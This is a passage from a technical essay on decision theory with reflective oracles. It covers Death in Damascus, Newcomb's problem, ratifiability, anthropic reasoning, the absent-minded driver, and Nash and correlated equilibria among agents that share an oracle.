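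Harper describes how a person might come to randomise by thinking the choice through. The person leans towards staying in Damascus, say with probability 0.6, takes this as evidence that Death will come to Damascus, and so starts to lean towards Aleppo. If the payoffs are symmetric, the probability settles at 1/2, and the person is then in effect a randomising device. Harper has to assume that Death can predict these probabilities but not the outcome of the final coin toss. With a reflective oracle, this doesn't have to be assumed separately, because each call uses fresh randomness.

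Harper also considers an uneven version, in which meeting Death costs 100 and staying in Damascus brings a bonus of 5 whether or not Death is there. He again gives the stable probability of staying as 1/2. That is right for a threshold predictor, but against a sampling predictor the agent would have to stay with probability 0.525 to be indifferent between the cities. The description "Death is a very good predictor" therefore doesn't determine what the agent does, even when the decision theory is fixed.

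### When a stable choice exists

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, turns this process of deliberation into a decision theory. An ideally rational agent's beliefs about its own actions must be in equilibrium, meaning they give it no reason to revise them. He calls the step-by-step process a crutch for seeing that an equilibrium exists. An ideal agent would be in equilibrium from the start, much like an agent whose oracle has always been reflective.

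To prove that an equilibrium exists, Arntzenius has to assume that the predictor's behaviour does not jump when the agent's probabilities change slightly. He defends this by arguing that the laws of physics are plausibly continuous, so no physical predictor could jump in this way. A threshold predictor does jump at 1/2, but an equilibrium still exists because the oracle may give any mixture of answers at 1/2, and one of those mixtures makes the agent indifferent.

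Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves a similar result with the finite version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. A ratifiable act exists if randomising carries no penalty and provides no evidence beyond what the actions in the mixture provide. He also shows how a predictor can violate the second condition. The agent must take a red box or a blue box, and the predictor puts $1,000 in the box it expects the agent to leave, or in the red box if it expects the agent to randomise. No act is then ratifiable, because an agent that randomises or is certain to take blue would do better with red, and an agent that is certain to take red would do better with blue.

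A predictor that is itself an oracle machine can't do this. It would have to put the money in the blue box if the agent takes red with probability exactly 1, and in the red box if the probability is any lower. If it asks the oracle about p = 1, the oracle must answer 0 when the probability is lower, but may give either answer when it is exactly 1. In one consistent outcome, therefore, the agent always takes the red box and the oracle answers 0 at least half the time. Whenever the oracle answers 0, the predictor puts the money in the red box, as it would for an agent that might randomise. The existence theorem guarantees a consistent outcome for every predictor of this kind, as long as the machines always stop.

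But it doesn't guarantee a good one. Harper discusses a game of Skyrms's with three shells and a very good predictor. If the predictor expects the agent to take shell 1, it puts 10 cents there and nothing elsewhere. If it expects shell 2, it puts $10 there and $100 under shell 3. If it expects shell 3, it puts $20 there and $200 under shell 2. Always taking shell 1 is ratifiable and pays 10 cents. If the predictor samples its prediction from the agent's probabilities, taking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and pays about $73 on average. Harper considers this mixture the intuitively rational choice, and Arntzenius adds a rule that an ideal agent is never in an equilibrium when a better one exists. The 2015 construction has no such rule. The agent gets 10 cents with some reflective oracles and an average of about $73 with others, and by Theorem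 3.1 it maximises expected utility in both cases. The choice of oracle matters more when a world contains several agents.

### Is there any reason to randomise?

One objection is that causal decision theory gives the agent no reason to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3 rather than simply pick a city. Once the agent has fixed its beliefs about where Death is, the expected utility of a mixed choice is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the two cities. If one city is better, going there beats the mixture, and if they are equally good, the mixture is no better than either.

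*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) makes this point with an example from the philosopher Andy Egan. You are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them both more likely to shoot and certain to miss. Hitting the tyrant is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Your probability of having the lesion is 0.3, which makes shooting worth 4. Conditional on shooting, the probability rises to 0.75, which makes shooting worth −5. Letting a coin decide doesn't help if using the coin is no evidence about the lesion. The probability then stays at 0.3 and shooting is still worth 4, but a coin that tells you to shoot half the time is worth only 2, so the mixture isn't ratifiable.

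Death differs from the lesion in that Death's prediction depends on the agent's probabilities, so it would change if the agent chose a different mixture. But once the probability of Death's location is fixed, the averaging argument still applies, and the agent has no reason to prefer a 2/3 gamble to going straight to Aleppo.

Joyce replies that the agent doesn't need to randomize. He borrows an interpretation of Nash equilibrium from the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which the probabilities describe what players believe, not coins they toss. When deliberation ends, all actions that still have positive probability are equally good, and the agent picks one. Arntzenius similarly holds that a mixed decision is nothing more than the agent's degrees of belief about what it will do, though he admits that this is "odd, to say the least". In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues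 that Arntzenius's version relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility in many of the relevant cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

The reply is easier to accept for a reflective-oracle agent than for a person. The agent's only options are 0 and 1, so it cannot choose to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Theorem 3.1 permits both options when they are equally good. The probability 2/3 comes from the oracle's table, not from the agent's preferences. Against a sampling Death, it has to be 2/3 because the two cities would not be equally good at any other probability.

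The agent also won't want to change its mind once the oracle has answered. Suppose the answer is Aleppo. Death's prediction used separate coins, so Death is still 2/3 likely to be in Aleppo, and Damascus is still no better. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) discusses a related old argument, traced to Ellery Eells and Jeffrey, that the two theories agree more often than they seem to. If a predictor can only foresee your choice through your beliefs and desires, and you already know those, then you learn nothing new about the prediction from your choice. The same is true of a reflective-oracle agent that randomises and knows q. Even an evidential agent that knew it one-boxed with probability 0.9 would expect $1,000 more from taking both boxes. Huttegger does not think the agreement is universal, and the argument does not directly cover an agent whose choice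 is certain, since that agent has no positive probability of doing otherwise to reason from.

The post *Dicing with death* describes a further objection, based on a 2014 case from Arif Ahmed. The agent can pay a small fee to let a coin choose between the cities, and Death can't predict the coin. Tossing it seems to raise the chance of survival from almost 0 to 1/2, but an undecided causal agent refuses to pay because it already thinks each city offers a 1/2 chance for free. Refusing looks like a fatal mistake for a person whom Death can predict almost perfectly, but it is the right decision for a reflective-oracle agent with symmetric payoffs. That agent's own choice is as unpredictable as the coin, so it survives half the time without paying the fee.

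Some philosophers reject the demand for ratifiable choices. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) defends an unratifiable pure option in a version of Death in Damascus because the option that then looks better is also unratifiable. Halpern thinks that an agent should take the action that causal decision theory ranks highest and accept any regret. The 2015 agent can't follow this advice in Death in Damascus, because an agent that was certain to go to Aleppo and regretted it would need an oracle that gave the wrong answer about E.

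## What changes if the choice also settles the predictor's copy

The causal agent two-boxes against a sampling predictor because its counterfactual model W_A(a) replaces the real call to its program A with the action a but leaves the predictor's call unchanged. Fallenstein and colleagues prove Theorem 3.1 for any counterfactual model that halts, so we can change which calls the model replaces without changing the oracle, the world or the payoffs. Figures below that are not attributed to an author come from applying these definitions.

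### Replacing every call

Suppose W_A(a) replaces both calls with a. W_A(1) then pays $1,000,000 and W_A(0) pays $1,000. After the same rescaling as before, E outputs 1 with probability about 0.999, so the oracle must answer 1. The agent one-boxes with certainty, the predictor's run also returns 1, and the agent gets the $1,000,000.

The drawback is that the model gets the outcomes wrong when the agent randomises. If an agent one-boxes half the time, the two calls use separate coins, so the world program produces $1,000,000, $1,001,000, $0 and $1,000 with probability 1/4 each. The model produces only $1,000,000 and $1,000, with probability 1/2 each. It gives zero probability to $0 and $1,001,000, which together occur half the time, so it violates the condition W = W_A(A).

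This does no harm in Newcomb's problem. The average is $500,500 either way, because the payoff is the sum of one amount that depends on the prediction and another that depends on the choice. The agent with this model also never randomises here, so the condition holds for it.

Whether the choice also settles the predictor's copy does matter in Death in Damascus. If the model replaces both calls, Death is always in the agent's city, both actions are worth 0, and the oracle may give any answer. The construction therefore permits both an agent that flips a fair coin, which still gets 0.375 against a sampling Death, and an agent that always goes to Aleppo, which always dies. Requiring W = W_A(A) makes things worse, because only an agent that never randomises meets this condition, and Death always finds that agent.

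Recognising calls to A is also a problem. A's action is the oracle's answer to the question (E, 1/2), so a predictor can ask the oracle the same question and get exactly the same distribution of answers without calling A. A threshold predictor doesn't call A either. If an agent's model replaces only explicit calls to A, it leaves both predictors' predictions unchanged, and the agent two-boxes.

### Spohn's argument that causal theorists should one-box

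Replacing the predictor's call looks like an obvious mistake to a causal theorist, since the prediction is in the past. Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he disagrees. He thinks the usual causal picture of Newcomb's problem leaves something out.

The usual causal diagram has arrows from the action and the prediction to the money, but none between the action and the prediction. Spohn's reflexive decision model adds a node for the decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that produce the agent's intention. The decision situation causes the action and, if the predictor responds to it, the prediction as well. Deciding to one-box then fills the box by ordinary forward causation. Removing the extra node produces an arrow from the action to the prediction, which represents their common cause rather than backward causation.

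Spohn finds the argument clearest in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems that you can't honestly intend to. Spohn replies that really deciding includes refusing to reconsider. A decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

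Spohn's argument differs from evidential decision theory. If a gene caused both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself were harmless, Spohn would smoke. He would abstain only if the desire itself caused the cancer. The argument also depends on where the common cause comes in the causal order. If it comes before the decision situation, as Eells assumed, then Eells's argument about agents that know their own beliefs and desires applies, and two-boxing is best.

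Spohn admits that his argument has trouble with the usual story, in which you first hear about the boxes after the predictor has acted. He suggests that you were committed to one-boxing all along and that deliberation only reveals this, much as you had a settled view on whether there are polar bears in Africa before anyone asked.

That sounds strange for a person, but less so for the program A, because its action comes from one entry in the oracle's table, the probability of answering 1 to (E, 1/2). The entry exists before either call and affects both, like Spohn's decision node. We can also ask what would follow if the entry were different, because Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for any set of questions and any answers to them, some oracle gives those answers and meets the two conditions on all the other questions. If the entry is fixed at 1, a threshold predictor must predict one-boxing,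 because its question about A is one of those other questions.

The objection is that the agent doesn't set the entry. Under the causal model, a reflective oracle must answer 0, so Spohn's question becomes one about a world whose oracle is wrong about E. There may also be more than one such oracle, and they can give different answers about what would have happened.

### An agent that may be the predictor's run

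Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study a route to one-boxing that keeps ordinary causation throughout. If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent should perhaps give some probability to being the simulation. A simulated agent's action decides whether the opaque box gets the million. The real agent's action only decides whether to leave $1,000 behind. With equal weights, one-boxing is better by

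0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The agent could put far less weight on being the simulation and still one-box, since one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever that weight exceeds 1/1001. But the simulated agent has to care about the real agent's payoff. If it cared only about what it collected from its own simulated boxes, it would take both.

Cooper and colleagues contrast this with views like Spohn's, in which the agent influences both the prediction and the physical choice. Here the agent influences only one of them and doesn't know which.

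For a reflective-oracle agent, W_A(a) would flip a fair coin to choose one of the two calls to A, replace that call with a, and run A normally for the other. E then outputs 1 with probability about 0.75, and the agent one-boxes with certainty. Unlike the model that replaces both calls, this one satisfies W = W_A(A) for every agent, including those that randomise, because replacing one call with a fresh draw from A changes nothing. The causal agent's model also satisfies this condition, which is the only constraint Fallenstein and colleagues place on the counterfactual model. The constraint therefore allows both two-boxing and one-boxing in the same world with the same predictor.

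The agent also does better in Death in Damascus. Let q be the probability that it goes to Aleppo, and suppose Death samples. If the agent is the real chooser, Aleppo is worth 1 − q and Damascus 0.5q, as before. If it is the copy Death runs, choosing Aleppo sends Death there, which is worth 0.5(1 − q) to the real agent, and choosing Damascus is worth q. When both cases get equal weight, the two actions are equally good only at q = 1/2. The expected utility is then 0.375, the most any policy can get against this Death, compared with 1/3 for the causal agent.

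Equal weights are natural when the world always contains exactly two runs. Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. It flips a coin to decide whether to fill the box at random or to simulate the agent and follow its choice. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. Judging how likely the agent is to be the simulation has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't tell the wakings apart. "Halfers" keep the probability of each coin outcome at 1/2, which gives the agent a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" weight each situation by how often the agent should expect to be in it, which gives 1/3.

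Both groups one-box here, but only the thirders' weights match the value of the policy. Under those weights, one-boxing is better by about $332,667 per run. The world contains 1.5 runs on average, for a total of $499,000, which is the gap between the two policies. Under the halfers' weights, one-boxing is better by $249,250 per run, for a total of only $373,875.

This reasoning assumes that the predictor runs a copy of the agent. A threshold predictor doesn't, so the agent has no reason to think it might be inside the prediction, and it two-boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with any prediction that behaves exactly as it does, because identification should depend on how a thing behaves, not on what it is made of. This argument has some merit. A predictor could find q by binary search and then predict one-boxing with probability q, without ever running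 the agent. Nobody could distinguish it from a sampling predictor by its predictions, so it would be odd if the agent's choice depended on which of the two it faced.

Their general rule, which doesn't require simulations, depends on how each predictor's behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's probabilities. A threshold predictor behaves the same when q drops from 1 to 0.99, so under this rule the agent has no influence over it at that point. The main results also assume that predictors respond smoothly.

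When responses aren't smooth, there may be no reasonable weights that work. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if the agent will drink it with any positive probability. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects never to drink concludes that the wine is safe and wants to drink it. It doesn't help if the agent thinks it might be the predictor, because the predictor's action makes no difference to an agent that won't drink.

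A reflective oracle removes this difficulty. The predictor has to ask the oracle whether A drinks with probability above 0, and if A never drinks, the oracle may answer either way. If it answers "yes" with probability at least 1/101, drinking is no longer attractive, and even the ordinary causal agent abstains. Abstaining is the only consistent outcome, because any positive probability of drinking would make the poison certain.

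### The absent-minded driver

The agreement between weighted causal choice and the best policy is older than its use for predictors. It appears in the problem of the absent-minded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced and then defended against critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver can leave the motorway at the first exit for a payoff of 0, at the second for 4, or drive past both for 1. The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he continues with probability p each time, his expected payoff is

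4p(1 − p) + p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

When he reconsiders at an exit, he assumes that he follows this policy everywhere else. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so the thirder's weights are 3/5 and 2/5. Leaving yields 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, a weighted average of 1.6. Continuing yields 2 at the first exit, given his policy at the second, and 1 at the second. This also averages 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

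Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, proves a general version in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). UDT is updateless decision theory, which picks the policy with the highest expected utility judged from the start. SIA is the self-indication assumption, which here gives the thirder's weights. The agent has no memory and sees only its current observation. Suppose an agent with a UDT policy shifts a little probability from one action to another on some observation. Its expected utility from the start changes in proportion to the expected number of times it makes that observation, multiplied by the average gain from the switch under the SIA weights. If the switch were a causal improvement, it would also raise the expected utility from the start, so the original policy could not have been the best.

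A policy can pass the causal test without being the best one. Suppose the driver instead gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for taking the second and 2 for continuing past both. Always continuing is then the best policy. But a driver who always takes the first exit knows that he is at the first exit, and that if he continued just this once, he would leave at the second and get 0. So he keeps his policy and gets 1. In a more extreme example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who wakes twice without memory and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. At each waking, Theodora behaves as if she ran Dorothea's program three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea's best policy, cooperating with probability about 0.88, passes the causal test, but so does her worst, cooperating with probability about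 0.36.

People also dispute whether the driver should treat his other decision as fixed. If he supposes that the probability he picks now will also apply at any later exit, the only policy he can stick to is leaving with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when judged from the start. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) see no paradox, because a driver at one exit determines only what he does there. Piccione and Rubinstein reply by asking what "mysterious psychic process" convinces him that he would change his action only once, when he will face identical circumstances later.

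A reflective-oracle agent that knows its own probabilities has an answer to this: its two calls use separate coins, so an unusual result at one exit is no evidence about the other. But the condition W = W_A(A) fails in the driver's problem. The weighted model gives an average payoff of 1.6, while the world program gives 4/3, because the model double-counts trips that reach the second exit. The condition holds in Newcomb's problem only because every run of that world contains both calls.

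Taylor notes that the theorem covers Newcomb's problem only if the predictor runs a copy of the agent and someone has marked that copy as a place where the agent acts. She is unsure how to extend the result to other cases, such as those where the agent simulates the predictor.

### Choosing the whole policy

If the best policy is the standard, the agent could search for it directly. For each q, it would work out what the world yields when every call to A returns 1 with probability q, and then adopt the best q. This also works with predictors that never run A, since they respond to q too. The table compares this approach with the other readings, using a sampling predictor in both problems.

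| What the agent treats as open | Newcomb's problem | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| The real call | Two-boxes, $1,000 | Aleppo with probability 2/3, utility 1/3 |
| Both calls together | One-boxes, $1,000,000 | Any probability, utility from 0 to 0.375 |
| One call, equally likely to be either | One-boxes, $1,000,000 | Aleppo with probability 1/2, utility 0.375 |
| The probability behind both calls | One-boxes, $1,000,000 | Aleppo with probability 1/2, utility 0.375 |

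Choosing a policy also avoids bad equilibria like the one in Skyrms's three-shell game. Always taking shell 1, which pays 10 cents, remains an equilibrium even if the agent thinks it might be the copy the predictor runs, because changing a single action gains nothing. An agent that compares policies randomizes almost evenly between the other two shells and averages about $82.59, more than the $73 from the mixture that Harper considers rational.

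One objection is that "the best policy" depends on how policies are judged. Cooper and colleagues judge policies by what they are evidence for. A causal theorist who asks which policy it would have been best to commit to must specify when the commitment would have been made. If the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, any later commitment comes too late to affect the prediction, and a causal theorist would still advise two-boxing.

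A more technical problem is that a best policy may not exist. Against a threshold predictor, an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.51 always gets the million and also takes the extra $1,000 in 49% of cases, for an average of $1,000,490. A probability of 0.501 raises the average to $1,000,499. At exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer the predictor either way. Unless it always answers "one-box" there, every policy can be improved on by one-boxing with a probability slightly above 1/2.

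With a second agent in the world, there may be no consistent outcome even if each agent always has a best reply. Suppose the world runs player 1's program twice and pays it 1 if the two outputs agree, plus 0.1 if the first output differs from player 2's action. Player 2 wants to match that first output. Let q and r be the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 choose 1. Player 1's expected payoff is

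q² + (1 − q)² + 0.1 × (q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r).

For any r, this curve is lowest somewhere in the middle and highest at one or both ends, so player 1's best policy is always q = 0 or q = 1. If q = 1, player 2 plays 1, and player 1 would get 1.1 instead of 1 by switching to q = 0. If q = 0, player 2 plays 0, and player 1 would do better with q = 1. At r = 1/2, q = 0 and q = 1 are equally good for player 1, but player 2 has no reason to randomise against either, so no pair of policies is stable.

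Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply here because player 1's set of best policies at r = 1/2 contains 0 and 1 but nothing in between. Randomising filled this gap for the liar machine, but here it loses player 1 money because it makes the two runs disagree.

An agent that changes one call at a time avoids this problem. If player 1 gives equal weight to being either run, both players always choosing 1 is stable, because changing a single call would gain 0.1 but lose the agreement payoff of 1. Both always choosing 0 is also stable, and so is both choosing at random, which is the worst policy player 1 could have against that opponent. Player 1 could also restore stability at the policy level by tossing one coin in advance and using the result in both runs, but separate oracle calls don't provide a shared coin.

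## Games between copies and which equilibrium the oracle selects

The agent from the 2015 construction can play against another agent without any change to its design, because the opponent is part of its world program. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that causal agents that share a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, and in those games the outcome depends on which reflective oracle the agents share.

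### Theorem 4.1

Suppose a world contains n agents, A₁ to Aₙ, each of which chooses 0 or 1. The world program runs all of them and passes their actions to a machine F, which returns the outcome. Agent i's counterfactual model replaces that agent's action with a and runs the other agents as usual:

W_i(a) = F(A₁, …, a, …, Aₙ), with a in the i-th place.

Each agent i also has its own utility function u_i and comparison machine E_i, which works as in the single-agent case. The agent's action is A_i = O(E_i, 1/2).

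This world also defines an ordinary game, in which player i's payoff from a list of actions is the expected value of u_i when F receives that list. Let s_i be the probability that agent i chooses 1. By Theorem 4.1, s₁ to sₙ form a Nash equilibrium of the game if and only if O is reflective on the questions (E₁, 1/2) to (Eₙ, 1/2).

The proof applies the single-agent theorem to each of the n agents. In a Nash equilibrium, a player gives positive probability only to actions that have the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. Here that payoff is the expected utility of W_i(a), because the model runs the other agents with their true probabilities. By Theorem 3.1, agent i picks an action with the highest expected utility exactly when O is reflective on (E_i, 1/2). The agents therefore play a Nash equilibrium exactly when O is reflective on all n questions.

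Every reflective oracle therefore makes the agents play a Nash equilibrium. To show that every Nash equilibrium also comes from some reflective oracle, we start with a game whose payoffs are rational numbers and let F return the list of actions, so that the payoffs don't depend on the oracle. We take any equilibrium and use its probabilities as the oracle's answers to the n questions. By the extension theorem mentioned with Spohn's argument, some oracle gives these answers and is reflective on all other questions. By Theorem 4.1, the n chosen answers are also correct, so the whole oracle is reflective.

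Theorem 5.1 goes in the opposite direction, using the earlier construction to turn a finite list of oracle questions into a game with main, copy and auxiliary players. The step that needs proof is that each copy player ends up with the same bias as its main player.

Let x be the main player's probability of choosing 1 and y the copy player's. The copy player gets 1 if it matches the auxiliary player and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player gets 1 if it chooses 0 while the copy player chooses 1 and the main player chooses 0, or if it chooses 1 while the copy player chooses 0 and the main player chooses 1. Otherwise it gets 0. Choosing 0 therefore has expected value y(1 − x) for the auxiliary player, and choosing 1 has expected value x(1 − y). The difference is y − x. If y were larger than x, the auxiliary player would always choose 0 and the copy player would match it, so y would be 0 and could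 not be larger than x. If y were smaller than x, both would always choose 1, so y would be 1 and could not be smaller than x. So y equals x in every equilibrium.

In the game for the liar machine, the main player gets 1/2 for choosing 0. If it chooses 1, it gets 0 when the copy player also chooses 1 and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1 − x, where x is the probability that the copy player chooses 1. The only equilibrium has x = 1/2, which is the answer every reflective oracle must give.

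### Defection between copies

Fallenstein and colleagues do not work through any games between copies, but the results below follow from Theorem 4.1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, let 1 stand for cooperating, and divide the payoffs used earlier by 5 to get utilities. Those payoffs were 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. If the other player cooperates with probability p, E outputs 1 with probability 0.4 − 0.1p. This is below 1/2 for every p, so every reflective oracle must answer 0, and both agents defect and get a payoff of 1 each.

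Playing against a copy makes no difference, because the causal model does not replace the copy's call. If the model replaced both calls, the agent would compare a payoff of 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and it would cooperate. It would also cooperate if the model replaced one of the two calls at random and counted only one particular copy's payoff, because cooperating would then be worth 2.5 + 0.5p and defecting 1 + 1.5p. Mutual defection therefore results from the causal model, as two-boxing did, and the choice of oracle cannot change it.

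### One question, one probability

Being copies does matter in games where the equilibrium isn't unique. If a game treats both players alike, two agents can run literally the same code. Write G(a, b) for the payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, of a player who chooses a against an opponent who chooses b. The comparison machine E runs A as the opponent and outputs 1 with probability

(G(1, A) − G(0, A) + 1)/2,

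and A is again O(E, 1/2). Both agents now ask the same question, and the oracle's table has only one entry for it. They use separate coins, so their actions can differ, but they must have the same probability q of choosing 1. This limits them to symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy. At least one always exists, because a reflective oracle always exists.

In hawk–dove, two players compete for something valuable. Two hawks fight and get −2 each. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Two doves share and get 1 each. Against an opponent that plays hawk with probability q, playing hawk earns 2 − 4q on average and playing dove earns 1 − q. These are equal at q = 1/3, which is the only symmetric equilibrium. At this equilibrium, the copies fight in 1/9 of games and each earns 2/3 on average.

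If the two programs were not identical, the oracle could also assign hawk to one and dove to the other. Neither player would want to change, and they would earn an average of 1 each, more than identical programs average in equilibrium. A trivial difference in the code, such as an instruction that never runs, is enough, because the agents would then ask about different machines. An input telling each agent which seat it occupied would also work.

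A shared coin would let the agents take turns, with one playing hawk on heads and the other on tails. Each would earn 1 on average. They could also earn 1 each by always playing dove, but a causal agent that expects a dove plays hawk, whereas neither agent has a reason to stop taking turns. To take turns, the agents need a way to tell themselves apart, because identical programs that see only the same coin always do the same thing. If they used the shared coin to play hawk one time in three, they would always both play hawk at the same time, and their average payoff would fall to 0 from the 2/3 they get by randomizing independently.

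### The stag hunt

Identical copies have only one equilibrium in hawk–dove, but three in the stag hunt. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each. A player who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If the other player hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4q, so it is better than hunting hare when q is above 3/4.

| Probability q of hunting stag | Probability that E outputs 1 | What the copies do | Average payoff to each |
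|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | Both hunt stag | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | Both hunt stag 9/16 of the time, only one does 6/16 of the time | 3 |
| 0 | 0.125 | Both hunt hare | 3 |

In every row, the oracle answers the question about E correctly, the agents have true beliefs about each other, and each maximises expected utility given what the other does. The agents' code and the payoffs are the same in every row, so the rows differ only in the entry in the oracle's table, which determines whether each agent gets 3 or 4.

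Trembling-hand equilibrium, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium that excludes some implausible equilibria, carries over directly to reflective oracles. The *MIRIx Stanford report*, an account of a 2015 workshop that Jessica Taylor attended, defines a "trembling hand" reflective oracle by adding a little noise to oracle calls, finding a reflective oracle for the noisy programs, and letting the noise shrink to zero. This excludes an implausible equilibrium in a game that pays both players 1 if both choose 1 and pays nothing otherwise. Both choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any chance that the other player chooses 1 by mistake makes 1 the better choice. The definition doesn't help in the stag hunt, where all three equilibria survive a small amount of noise.

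### Who chose the oracle?

Fallenstein and colleagues present their theorem as a foundation for classical game theory. An obvious objection is that such a foundation should explain how players coordinate, but here the shared oracle coordinates them. The same entry in the oracle's table is both the probability with which one agent acts and the probability that the other agent expects, so the two are always equal. Wyeth and colleagues similarly say that the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. They also criticize standard game theory for giving no reason why players should learn to play any particular equilibrium.

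The objection matters because the theorem fails if the agents have different oracles, even if both are reflective. Suppose one stag hunter uses an oracle with q = 1, and its copy uses an oracle with q = 0. The first hunts the stag alone and gets 0. Its oracle is right about every machine that uses that oracle, but its opponent uses a different one. In hawk–dove, two agents that ask different questions could each have an oracle that makes its owner the hawk and the other agent the dove. Both would then play hawk and get −2 each. This problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is better whatever the agent expects.

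Wyeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify giving all players the same oracle. They argue that the assumption suits an agent predicting itself, that a common culture could play the oracle's role, and that the players might be subagents of a single agent. The first and third arguments are convincing, since the parts of one agent can share whatever it uses to make predictions. The second is plausible for the stag hunt, where people who grew up with the same customs may know that everyone hunts stag. But it assumes that a custom already exists, and answering the objection mostly requires explaining how players arrive at one.

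If two copies' code includes the search that finds a limit-computable reflective oracle, and the search tries its tables of answers in a fixed order, both copies approach the same oracle. This explains why they share an oracle, but the equilibrium they reach then depends on the order of the search, which has nothing to do with a stag being worth more than a hare. Agents with different code don't have this reason to share an oracle. They might learn about each other over repeated games, but the convergence results for such games also assume that all players share an oracle.

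### An oracle with correlated answers

An ordinary reflective oracle flips a new coin for every call, so it can't provide the shared coin that would help in hawk–dove. Jessica Taylor's *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* describes a version that can. It starts with a finite set of machines that provably halt. An oracle is then a list of definite answers, one for each machine, drawn from a probability distribution D. All machines consult the same list, so the answers that different machines receive can be correlated.

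The questions also take a different form. Each machine outputs a list of options and a rule that gives each option's value under every possible oracle, and the oracle replies with the number of an option. D is reflective if, whenever a machine M has a positive probability of receiving answer a, option a has the highest expected value on M's list once we condition D on M having received a.

In a game, player i's machine lists that player's actions and values each by its payoff against the answers the other players receive. Reflective distributions correspond exactly to *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a list of recommended actions and privately gives each player its own, and no player expects to gain by deviating. For hawk–dove, D can give "hawk" to player 1 and "dove" to player 2 half the time, and the reverse otherwise. A player that receives "hawk"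 knows that the other plays dove, so hawk is worth 2 and dove 1. If it receives "dove", it knows that the other plays hawk, so dove is worth 0 and hawk −2. Both players therefore follow their answers and earn 1 on average.

The 2015 workshop had tried a simpler definition, which the *MIRIx Stanford report* calls a "joint Nash equilibrium". It requires only that an action be best against the overall distribution of the other players' actions, without conditioning on anything. Under this definition, the hawk–dove players may both play hawk a third of the time and both play dove otherwise, because each faces a hawk with probability 1/3 overall and so is indifferent. But this arrangement gives an average payoff of 0, and a player that noticed it was about to play hawk could infer that the other was too, and would switch to dove. Taylor's definition rules this out by conditioning on the answer.

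Taylor's main motivation is mathematical. The set of ordinary reflective oracles is not convex, so the outcome can jump when the agents' programs change slightly, which makes decision problems hard to analyse. In the stag hunt, for example, oracles with q = 0 and q = 1 are both reflective, but one with q = 1/2 is not, since stag would be worth only 2. If answers can be correlated, a fair coin can decide whether both players receive "stag" or both receive "hare". Each player then does best by following the answer it receives, and the average payoff is 3.5. Taylor proves that any mixture of two reflective distributions is also reflective, because an answer that is best under the conditional beliefs from each distribution is also best under any average of those beliefs.

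Reflective distributions may also be easier to compute. Approximate correlated equilibria can be found in polynomial time, and Taylor conjectures that approximate reflective distributions over a finite set of questions can be too.

None of this matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player receives "cooperate" and infers that the other player cooperates with probability p, which may be as high as 1. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, so "cooperate" was not the best answer. The player learns about its opponent from the answer but still evaluates its own action causally, so both players defect.

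The construction also doesn't cover literal copies. To avoid liar paradoxes, Taylor requires that a machine's question not depend on its own answer. Two players with identical code would share one machine and therefore one answer, so a question about the opponent's action would depend on its own answer. In hawk–dove, no shared answer would be consistent, because if it were "hawk", each player would know it faced a hawk and would do better playing dove, and if it were "dove", each would do better playing hawk. For the turn-taking arrangement to work, the copies must differ in some way, such as by seat number, so that each has its own machine.

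### Oracles chosen for their outcomes

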